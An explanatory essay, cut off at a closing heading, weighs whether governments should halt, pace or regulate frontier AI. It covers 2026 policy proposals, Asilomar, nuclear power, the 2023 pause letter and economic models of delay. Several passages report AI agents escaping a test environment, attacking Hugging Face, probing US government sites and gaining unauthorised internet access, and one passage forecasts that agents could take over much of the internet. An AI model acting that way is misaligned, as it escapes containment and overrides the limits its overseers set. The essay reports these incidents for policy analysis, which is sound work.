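# Should governments stop or slow AI development? The arguments, the cases and the influence of political ideology

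## What stopping, slowing and adapting to AI would mean

Governments disagree about whether to halt the development of advanced artificial intelligence, slow it, set safety rules for it, or leave it alone and prepare society for the results. The dispute is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These can write software and answer scientific questions, and they increasingly work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. Most of the leading developers are American, including OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind.

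People on every side of the dispute use "stop", "slow" and "regulate" loosely. To see what a given proposal would do, it helps to know how a company makes an AI model.

### Making a frontier model, and where a government can step in

A developer begins with computing power, or compute, which comes from many thousands of specialised chips in data centres. The developer first uses them for pretraining, in which the model learns its basic abilities from a very large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the most expensive and time-consuming stage. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The developer then tests the model for dangerous abilities and releases it. In practice the stages overlap, and a company's own staff may use a model for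 months, including to help build its successor, before any customer sees it.

A government can act at each of these points. It can control who buys the chips, as the United States does when it restricts exports to China. It can also set conditions on training runs above a certain size. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* (2026) summarises Anthropic's proposal of June 2026. The proposal would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A compute threshold is convenient because an official can apply it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it becomes outdated. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall, so it wants a yearly review and an eventual switch to thresholds based on what models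 can do.

Later in the process, a law can require outsiders to test the model and let an agency block its release or withdraw it from sale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares this to aircraft inspection. In August 2026 the White House had its own plan to vet frontier models before wide release, according to the technology columnist Siegler (2026) in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, release is the last chance to act, because nobody can recall the copies.

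The stage at which a check applies matters a good deal, because a check at release still lets a company train stronger models and use them internally. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also develops AI, endorsed slowing down in September 2026. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. A slowdown that affected only customers would also do little about accidents inside a laboratory, and the worst incident of 2026 happened during a test.

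### The options, from a ban to adaptation

The most severe option is a permanent ban. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, which usually means AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Casar summarizes the aim as banning "AI too powerful for humans to control", so the bill targets a level of ability rather than AI in general.

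A moratorium is a halt for a fixed time or until someone meets a condition. In 2023 Musk and others signed an open letter that asked for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. A conditional moratorium would allow training to restart only after some proof of safety, so its effect would depend largely on who judges the proof. If no developer could ever satisfy the condition, the moratorium would be a ban.

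Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the 2023 idea made little sense at the time. He always questioned what anyone would do with the extra months. Models then could barely act in the world, so there was little dangerous behaviour to study, whereas he thinks current models give researchers plenty to work on. He now wants to slow the growth of capabilities enough for safety work to keep up, which he calls pacing. He writes that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". His later proposals include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop still more advanced ones.

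Amodei firmly distinguishes pacing AI development from stopping it, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable". The distinction is less sharp than this suggests, because a 60-day wait is a short moratorium on one use of one model. In practice, pacing and stopping differ in how much work continues in the meantime.

Safety duties without a speed limit are the next step down from pacing. A developer has to do certain things, such as publish its safety plans or report serious incidents, but may otherwise move as fast as it likes. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are transparency measures of this kind. The "kill switch" requirement that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed in September 2026 is also a safety duty without a speed limit. Such duties can still slow a developer down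 if, for example, an agency may block its model for failing a test, but the law sets no pace for other developers.

Governments could also choose to add no new rules. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said in September that industries can "self-regulate", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. Existing laws would still apply, so somebody who used an AI system to commit fraud would still be guilty of fraud. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) make that point in *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. But they also want Congress to act, mainly by punishing harmful uses, setting one national standard for transparency and investing in research and infrastructure. Their proposal falls somewhere between light safety duties and no new rules.

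Adaptation, finally, means reducing the harm from AI by changing defences, institutions and work, without restricting which models companies may build. Examples include better protection against cyberattacks and biological attacks, and support for people who lose their jobs. It is the least severe option because it puts no limits on developers, but a government can combine it with any of the others, and it competes with slowing down only when someone proposes it as a substitute. Anthropic's June proposals, for example, combined binding tests with money for defences and a separate plan for job losses.

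The phrase "regulate AI" is therefore nearly useless on its own. Someone who says it may want a moratorium, a limit on pace or a set of safety duties, which would have very different effects on what gets built. House Democrats demanded in September 2026 that Congress cancel a recess to pass AI regulations, and Kennedy proposed his kill switch. These could both be reported as a "slowdown", even though a kill switch doesn't slow development until someone uses it.

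### Why the question became urgent in 2026

Part of the answer is that the people building the models said progress had sped up. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, wrote in June that models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's "When AI builds itself" (June 2026) gave a figure for one of those companies: Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September Amodei was describing progress since roughly that summer as drastically faster, and he put this down mainly to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. (People call it "full" when no human takes part.)

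These are a developer's reports about itself. A share of code is also a poor measure of how fast research moves, because a model can write most of the lines while people still decide what to try. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also called progress "extremely rapid" in an August 18 post carried in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). He said OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety.

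The incidents are easier for outsiders to check. In July a large group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment meant to contain them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to. As Amodei concedes, the incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. But he thinks that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with the same faults could take over much of the internet. That is a bold forecast from one executive, but the underlying worry doesn't depend on it, because the agents had plainly acted outside their instructions and escaped containment.

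In late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer while searching US government websites. The agents didn't appear to have exposed any non-public information, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By October 23 OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

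OpenAI responded by stopping some of its own work, several times. After the July attack it suspended research tasks in which its models could run code or reach the internet. In August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it meant to release and, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reported, kept its largest planned run on hold. In late September it paused training of its latest models, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The Associated Press connected this last pause with the government websites. Reuters gave the cause as a research model that had gained limited internet access that month. Training resumed on October 1, about a week after the announcement, and OpenAI made the restart public on October 23. (Anthropic later put off pretraining its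 next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported.)

The pauses show that a leading developer can stop when it decides to, but they are weaker evidence that companies would stop for long, or while a rival was catching up. OpenAI's lasted days or weeks, and OpenAI itself set the condition for restarting and judged that it had met it. In The Week's summary, the journalist Shakeel Hashim describes a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would gain from slowing the race but each company has a strong incentive to defect. He thinks governments exist to solve this kind of problem. Johnson and President Trump reply that the United States faces the same dilemma with China, where American law doesn't apply. Much of the case for and against slowing down depends on which of these two races a government can influence.

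### Where ideology comes in

By September 2026 the dispute looked partisan, but not entirely. House Democrats wanted new laws, while Trump called the warnings of catastrophe "a hoax" and Johnson warned against losing to China. Yet Kennedy, a Republican, had his bill, and Vice President JD Vance told companies to stop if they were "building Frankenstein". Ideology is a fairly stable set of political values and beliefs about things like markets and state power. It differs from party membership, and it can shape a person's view of AI in several ways.

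Political ideology can influence people's positions through their values. Suppose two people agree on every fact, including the chance of a disaster, how many medicines a delay would hold up, and the odds that China would use the time. One gives great weight to liberty and wants very strong grounds before the state forbids research. The other cares more about security, or about equality and who will own the gains, and accepts a ban more readily. More evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement, and it would be wrong to call either of them biased because of it.

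Ideology can also influence what people believe about the facts. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Neither estimate is compatible with calling the danger "a hoax", so somebody must be wrong. People's feelings about government have no bearing on which view is closest to the truth, but they may well affect which one people believe. People who distrust the state have a reason to hope the danger is small, because a large one would invite government intervention, while those who distrust big technology companies may be too quick to believe the worst of their products.

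Political ideology can also influence opinion through loyalty. A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, and supporters may adopt that position without weighing the issue. A clear sign of this is that supporters change their opinion when the leader does, without new evidence.

Ideology can bias people only when their preferences shape their factual beliefs or when loyalty leads them to follow their party, and even then it doesn't always. The evidence on catastrophe is thin enough for honest people to read it differently, and someone with little time may sensibly follow a party whose judgement has been good before. Preference or loyalty becomes bias when it keeps someone believing what the evidence would otherwise have led them to reject.

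Finding bias in a speaker doesn't refute the argument. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, said it was "suspicious of early movers who call for government regulation", because Amodei and Altman would gain if the government entrenched them. It's reasonable to worry about regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the firms they regulate. A similar worry could apply to Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups and argues for rules that suit them. But whether a more capable group of badly behaved agents would do more damage doesn't depend on who stands to profit from saying so. The newsletter writer Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some people read Amodei's essay as marketing ahead of a share sale. He still takes its argument at face value, reasoning that a reader can find flaws in it without questioning the motive.

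A speaker's motive matters when people have to take a claim on trust. Outsiders can't easily check how fast research is moving inside Anthropic, and a company with something to gain deserves less trust on that point than on an argument anyone can check.

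## Three earlier attempts to hold back a technology

History has examples for both sides of the argument about slowing AI. In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own genetic experiments, and within a year they had agreed how to start again. Resistance to nuclear power lasted much longer, and in Germany it probably led to additional deaths. The third attempt was an open letter about AI in March 2023, and no leading developer paused because of it.

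### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. They called the product recombinant DNA. To copy it they usually put it into E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut and can swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. A laboratory might therefore make a dangerous microbe by accident and then lose control of it.

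Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was among the first to face the problem. He was working with genes from a tumour virus, and a colleague warned him that they could get into E. coli. Berg didn't plan to put them there, but he couldn't be sure his staff were safe, so he held off on the experiment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Others were less cautious, and by the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into E. coli, using a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reported that other scientists then asked for plasmids, some of them for the kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up.

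In a July 1974 letter to the journal *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a committee under Berg asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974). One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Other work could go on, although the letter urged care with animal DNA. It also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of this research, to consider setting up an advisory committee, and called for an international conference early in 1975. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that worthwhile experiments would suffer.

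Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine says that everyone observed the halt. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with lawyers and 16 journalists present, to decide whether to end the halt. They agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under strict rules.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle behind the rules, which was that containment should match the estimated risk. The safest experiments required only laboratory coats and a ban on eating, while the riskiest required air locks and showers at the exit. Scientists could also use bacteria bred to barely multiply outside a laboratory. According to the statement, this should improve safety by "many orders of magnitude". A few experiments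 remained off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The standards were to be strict at first and to change as people learned more.

The NIH turned this into detailed guidelines in July 1976. They assigned each kind of experiment levels of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria so weak that only one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. Legislators proposed several laws, but none passed. The NIH didn't need a law to enforce the guidelines, because it funded the vast majority of the projects and could withhold the money. Within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal, and the NIH, which had left itself room to amend the guidelines, relaxed them.

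The biologists had several advantages. Only a small number of groups could do the work, and most of them depended on the same funder. The halt covered two types of experiment, so few careers were at stake, and it lasted about seven months. The letter called for both the halt and the meeting that could end it. Weakened bacteria then gave researchers a practical way to restart. There was also no product to sell, and the Asilomar statement noted that nobody had yet found a practical application.

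The case shows that scientists can stop on suspicion alone. It doesn't show that stopping prevented a disaster, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared. One could call the whole thing a false alarm. But Berg and his colleagues had almost no data in 1974, and the price of getting some was a short delay. Berg later thought the early caution had helped the technology succeed, by reassuring the public among other things. (He was hardly a neutral judge.)

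### Nuclear power

The United States never declared a halt to nuclear power. It licensed reactors and kept adding safety requirements, while construction became slower and more expensive. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, companies started no new plants for decades.

American nuclear plants became more expensive to build as the industry gained experience, whereas manufacturing costs usually fall. In *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) studied 107 plants and found that costs more than doubled each time the country's total nuclear capacity doubled. Even among plants of the same standard design, the first was the cheapest in three of the four designs they examined.

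Many people blame regulation for the rise in construction costs, and the timing supports this view. Federal regulators had 21 guides to acceptable design and construction in 1971 and 143 in 1978. They often applied new guides to half-built plants, so crews had to tear out finished work. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, calls these retroactive rules the best-documented cause of the rise. It relies on *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which collected costs for 349 reactors in several countries. American plants that were under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident and opened later had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build.

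These ratios can't isolate the effect of regulation, because other things changed in the same years. Another popular figure comes from Eash-Gates and colleagues, who found that indirect costs, such as engineering and supervision, caused 72% of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster innovation, cites this figure and says most observers attribute the rise in labour costs to regulation. But bad planning creates work for engineers as well as new rules do, so this figure can't isolate the effect of regulation either.

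To separate the causes, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied in detail the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. The building's cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase directly to safety compliance, meaning inspections and procedures that interrupted work on site. Another 30% or so came from research and redesign. The remaining 40% or so came from declining performance on the building site, such as crews waiting for tools and materials.

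So for this building, regulation directly explains about 30% of the rise. The full share is probably larger, because engineers redesigned the building partly for safety and some of the lost productivity may have been an indirect effect of the rules. But the shell's direct costs were only 3 to 4% of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, so the 30% can't be applied to whole plants. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that might be expected to blame regulators, says their effect is hard to separate from that of bad management and design decisions. It adds that some rules followed accidents, such as a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975.

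Experience abroad suggests that costs didn't have to rise so much. Pielke calculates that South Korea, which built one standard design repeatedly, cut its costs by about 40% between its first reactor and its most recent ones. But the data are disputed. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, accuse Lovering and colleagues of cherry-picking and of ignoring problems with the French figures. They also object to the use of "overnight" costs, which leave out interest on construction loans. This omission matters when regulation causes delay, because each extra year of building adds interest.

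Whatever the exact share, the rules contributed to something close to a moratorium even though they set no limit on construction, and it was hard to reverse. Two recent reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia together cost about $35 billion, partly because the workforce had lost its experience during a 30-year gap. The second reactor was cheaper than the first.

Germany went further and closed reactors that were already running. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens, in power from 1998, banned new reactors and planned to shut the old ones by 2022. Angela Merkel's centre-right government then moved the last closure into the 2030s. In March 2011 an accident at the Fukushima plant in Japan brought an estimated 250,000 German protesters onto the streets, and within about two months Merkel's government had restored the 2022 deadline. Eight of the seventeen reactors closed at once.

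Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha (2022), in *The private and external costs of Germany’s nuclear phase-out*, estimated what the phase-out cost. As Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase*, the three economists trained a machine-learning model on data from 2010 to 2019 to predict each power plant's hourly output from factors such as demand, fuel prices and the supply of renewable energy. Because nobody can observe a Germany that kept its reactors, they compared two predictions, one with the phase-out and one in which the reactors kept running.

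In the comparison, coal plants and imported electricity replaced most of the lost nuclear power, even allowing for the faster growth of renewables. The phase-out cost society €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly the value of lives lost to air pollution from fossil fuels. An earlier version of the paper, *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020), put the cost at $12 billion a year and the extra deaths at 1,100. *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, spread those numbers, but the published range is lower and replaces them.

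The closures also reduced the risk of accidents and the amount of waste to store. These benefits are harder to measure, but the economists think a policymaker would have to overestimate the danger of an accident considerably to favour closure. That seems right for reactors with decades of operating history. Even so, 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey. Deschenes suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, but can't identify the particular people killed by coal plants.

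Opposition to nuclear power came mostly from the left, and in Germany it was one of the Greens' founding causes. But ideology explains only part of what happened, since a centre-right government shut eight reactors almost overnight under public pressure. American opinion has become more favourable to nuclear power. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* finds that 69% of Republicans and 52% of Democrats favour more of it, counting independents who lean to each party, and that the parties disagree less about it than about any other energy source.

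In a Gallup poll of March 2026, a record 46% of Americans said the country should put more emphasis on nuclear energy. Support was 52% among Republicans and 42% among Democrats, according to Energy Central's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, and 53% of Americans still opposed a plant in their own area. Kathy Hochul, the Democratic governor of New York, now wants more reactors in the state and has discussed the matter with Trump, according to the Washington Examiner's *Support for nuclear power surges amid electricity price hikes* (2025). A party's view of a technology can evidently soften within a generation, so today's party positions on AI may not be permanent.

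### The 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with catastrophic risks, published its open letter soon after OpenAI released GPT-4. It called on all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful for six months, in a way that was public and verifiable. If companies didn't agree quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. It also asked for independent audits before training, public money for safety research, and government tracking of large pools of computing power.

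More than 30,000 people signed. Besides Musk, they included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang. Musk announced xAI that July, before the six months were over. The large laboratories kept investing in bigger models, and no government intervened. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

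The obvious objection was that nobody could enforce the letter. Bill Gates, who didn't sign, said that asking one group to pause wouldn't solve the problem, and others called the letter virtue signalling. A company that stopped alone would have lost ground to its competitors and couldn't easily have checked what they were doing. Supporters could fairly answer that the letter asked governments to step in, and that tracking computing power would in principle have made checking possible. But no tracking system existed in March 2023, and nobody could have built one in a few weeks.

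It isn't clear that a six-month pause would have changed much. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, so a pause might have had little effect on the leading company. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought the letter was far too weak. He wanted an indefinite halt, because making such systems safe could take decades.

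Other critics worried that a pause could make progress more dangerous by making it more sudden. A ban on large training runs doesn't stop factories from making chips or researchers from finding better methods. The unused chips and methods that build up are known as an overhang. When the ban ends, a developer can use them all at once, and its next model may be far stronger than its last.

Suppose, for illustration, that the computing power available for one training run quadruples every year, and a developer trains a new model every six months. Each model then uses twice the compute of the one before. If a pause makes the developer skip one model, the next uses four times as much compute as the last one before the pause. If two years pass between models, it uses sixteen times as much. Safety researchers never see the models in between, in which they might have found a problem while it was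 still small.

The best reply is that the jump only brings the developer to where it would have been without a pause. In the example, a model with sixteen times the compute arrives after two years either way, but with the pause, nothing stronger than the old model exists until then. People get less practice with intermediate models, but they have just as long before the stronger one arrives. The stockpile may also be smaller than the argument assumes, because companies that can't train large models have less reason to buy chips. A government could also end the pause gradually, by limiting how much training runs may grow each year.

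That last remedy needs years of enforcement, so the first objection applies to it too. When AI systems do much of the research, as companies say they increasingly do, better methods could accumulate quickly during a pause unless it covers that research as well. The overhang argument is therefore weak against a six-month pause, but good against a long one that restricts only large training runs and then ends abruptly.

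Researchers in AI ethics, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, had a different complaint. They considered the letter sensationalist and thought it diverted attention to a science-fiction future while AI was already hurting people. Okezue Bell and Marc Rotenberg, in The Hill's *The false choice holding up congressional action on AI* (2023), list some of the harms that concern this camp. AI systems discriminate against minorities and invade people's privacy, and companies train them using badly paid workers overseas. Many of these critics also distrust longtermism, a philosophy that gives great weight to the welfare of future generations and has influenced many people who worry about extinction.

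These critics wanted governments to regulate the products that companies were already selling, and they distrusted those companies at least as much as the signatories did. Both groups wanted to restrain large technology firms, but they disagreed about a pause, partly because they made different guesses about what AI would soon be able to do.

Bell and Rotenberg think Congress can deal with both present and future harms, and they blame the quarrel between the two camps for the lack of action. (Rotenberg had signed the letter.) It is hard to test whether the letter drew attention away from existing harms, because by late 2023 Congress had passed no major law on either kind of harm. The charge of science fiction is less convincing in one respect now that OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test and attacked another company. But this doesn't make extinction likely, and it doesn't address existing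 harms such as biased systems turning people down for jobs.

The letter did make the idea of a pause respectable, and some observers say it added to governments' sense of urgency about AI. In 2025 the same institute followed it with a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence.

### What AI shares with DNA research and nuclear power

The small number of groups involved helped the biologists, and AI has the same advantage. Few companies can afford the chips to train a frontier model, so a government would know which ones to approach. This advantage does not extend to less advanced models or to open-weight models that have already been released.

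Berg's colleagues depended on the NIH, whereas private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no official can halt a training run by withholding a grant. Governments do buy AI products and can restrict chip sales, but they would probably need a law to stop an American company from training a model.

Competition is also much fiercer among AI companies than it was among the biologists. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites Asilomar as a case in which research didn't get ahead of safety, but doubts that commercial rivals will show the restraint that scientific rivals sometimes do. It points out that Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for customers ahead of share sales that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. The biologists were ambitious and protested loudly, but each stood to lose mostly a few months and perhaps the credit for a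 discovery.

Even if AI developers were willing to stop, they would lack a good way to decide when to start again. The biologists could breed a weakened strain and measure how many bacteria survived outside the laboratory. AI developers have a form of physical containment, the sealed test environment, but OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026. Developers have no accepted equivalent of the weakened strain, which would be a powerful model known to be unable to do damage if it escaped. Biologists also learned a lot about later experiments from a few years of safe ones of the same kind, but AI developers might learn less about the next generation of models from a few years with the current one. The new models could have abilities that the old ones lacked.

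AI development most resembles nuclear power in its construction projects. Data centres, like reactors, are large and expensive, and companies plan them years ahead. New rules introduced during a training run could waste a great deal of money, as new rules did when reactors were half-built. This is a reason to write the rules before a run begins. But AI developers would probably recover from a halt more easily than reactor builders did, because their engineers could keep running and studying existing models and so would forget less.

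Germany's nuclear phase-out was harmful because coal replaced much of the lost power, and economists could calculate the damage because they knew how coal smoke affects people's health. It is harder to predict what would happen if American companies slowed AI development. Human workers might do the work instead, or customers might make do with older models or turn to Chinese developers. The effects of a slowdown would be very different in each case.

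## Economic models of how much delay is worth

The economists who estimated the cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out had years of data on power plants and air pollution. Nobody has comparable data on an AI catastrophe, so economists who study a slowdown have to assume many of their numbers. Their models show which assumptions a case for or against delay depends on, but they can't establish how long a government should wait.

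### The break-even rule

The simplest version fits on one line. A delay pays if:

fall in the probability of catastrophe × what a catastrophe would destroy > benefits people give up by waiting

Suppose, for illustration, that each person loses the equivalent of half a year of life if AI is delayed by a year, because cures and higher incomes arrive later, and would lose 40 years in a catastrophe. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.5 ÷ 40, or 1.25 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10% to 8% would justify the delay, but cutting it only to 9.5% would not.

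Under this rule, the case for delay depends on how much waiting reduces the risk. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 70% likely whether or not we wait has no reason to wait a year, though they may have a good reason never to build the technology. Someone who puts the risk at only 3% should still wait if a year of safety work would halve it.

### Jones: growth against extinction

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, asked how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for faster growth. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) uses two simple models. The numbers below come from the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023).

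In the simpler model, each year of running advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Jones chose a very high growth rate to give AI the benefit of the doubt, and he calls his risk figures "completely made up". To compare the two effects, he values a year of life at about $250,000, a typical American estimate and roughly six times average consumption of $40,000. A 1% chance of extinction is therefore equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should run the AI. If the risk is 2% a year, the equivalent loss is 12% and society should switch the AI off immediately.

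Society should eventually stop developing AI even if the risk is 1%. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them and another year of life matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the expected loss from the risk is as large as the gain from growth.

How soon that happens depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses a standard one:

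u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

Here c is consumption, ū is a constant that makes life better than death, and γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses value. When γ is 1, the formula becomes ū + log c, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and wellbeing can never exceed ū.

The choice of γ greatly changes how long society should run the AI. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, society should run it for 40 years, by which time people consume 55 times as much and the total risk of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

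In Jones's other model, society faces a one-off risk of extinction when it adopts AI. If people survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year, and AI may also halve the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when the alternative is never to use AI.

| γ | 10% growth, death rate unchanged | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate unchanged |
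|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Simple arithmetic explains the last column. With γ at 2, a person today has 6 units of wellbeing out of a possible 7. Infinite wealth can add only one more unit, and ordinary growth would supply part of that. Living longer isn't limited in this way, because every extra year brings the full 6 or 7 units. So a government that expects AI mainly to make people richer should accept a risk of a few percent at most, while one that expects AI to double lifespans might accept a risk above 25%.

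Jones himself finds the results with γ at 1 or below unappealing, and many economists prefer higher values. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that, with a level of risk aversion it treats as realistic, a planner would avoid transformative AI in nearly all scenarios unless it was almost completely safe.

These cutoffs are easy to misuse in an argument about a pause, because they compare using AI with never using it. A pause gives up only the benefits of the years spent waiting. Even if AI is worth using at a 4% risk, it may be better to wait a year and use it when the risk is 2%. Jones leaves safety research out of his calculations, but he says it may be best to delay until the risk can't fall any further.

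*'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to cover pauses. In August 2025 Houlden reported that an error in his code had stopped it from finding the best overall answer, and that with the error fixed, a pause did turn out to be optimal under some assumptions.

### Acemoglu and Lensman: learning before it's too late

Daron Acemoglu, who signed the 2023 letter, and Todd Lensman, both at MIT, studied how fast an economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful. In their model, published in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may prove to have seriously damaging uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some sectors that have switched can't switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get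 rid of chatbots even after it became clear that they harmed learning.

Irreversibility gives society a reason to wait, because society learns more about the risk as time passes. In the model's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that none is coming. After 20 such years, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, lowers the 20% to about 8%. Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage should therefore adopt the new technology first, and the rest should follow as confidence grows.

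Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half the sectors can't switch back to the old technology and that a disaster costs between one and five times what the affected sector produces. If output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and 2.6% with the new one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If output grows by 3.8% with the new technology, it should take almost 60. In their model, faster growth justifies slower adoption because it also makes the technology's harmful uses more powerful. It also puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay loses relatively little.

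Private firms would move faster than this because they bear only part of the damage. A government could tax the technology's use sector by sector, or keep it out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk looks low enough.

Faster growth is a reason to adopt the technology more slowly only if the potential damages are large. If a disaster's damage to a sector would be smaller than the technology's output there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, although some caution is still worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman also say that faster adoption can become optimal if regulation can prevent misuse.

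A more questionable assumption is that society learns at the same speed no matter how many sectors use the technology. If people discover the dangers mainly by using it, a few sectors should start early as an experiment. The same objection applies to delaying stronger models, because several years of using a weak model without incident would reveal little about a strong one that nobody had trained.

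The model also concerns adoption. A company that trained a dangerous system but kept it in a laboratory would not count as adopting it, even if the system escaped from a test, as OpenAI's agents did. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore make a decent case for restricting risky uses and a weaker one for halting training. Their model doesn't cover the explosive growth that Jones considers, because it works only if growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4%.

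### Bostrom: the people who die while waiting

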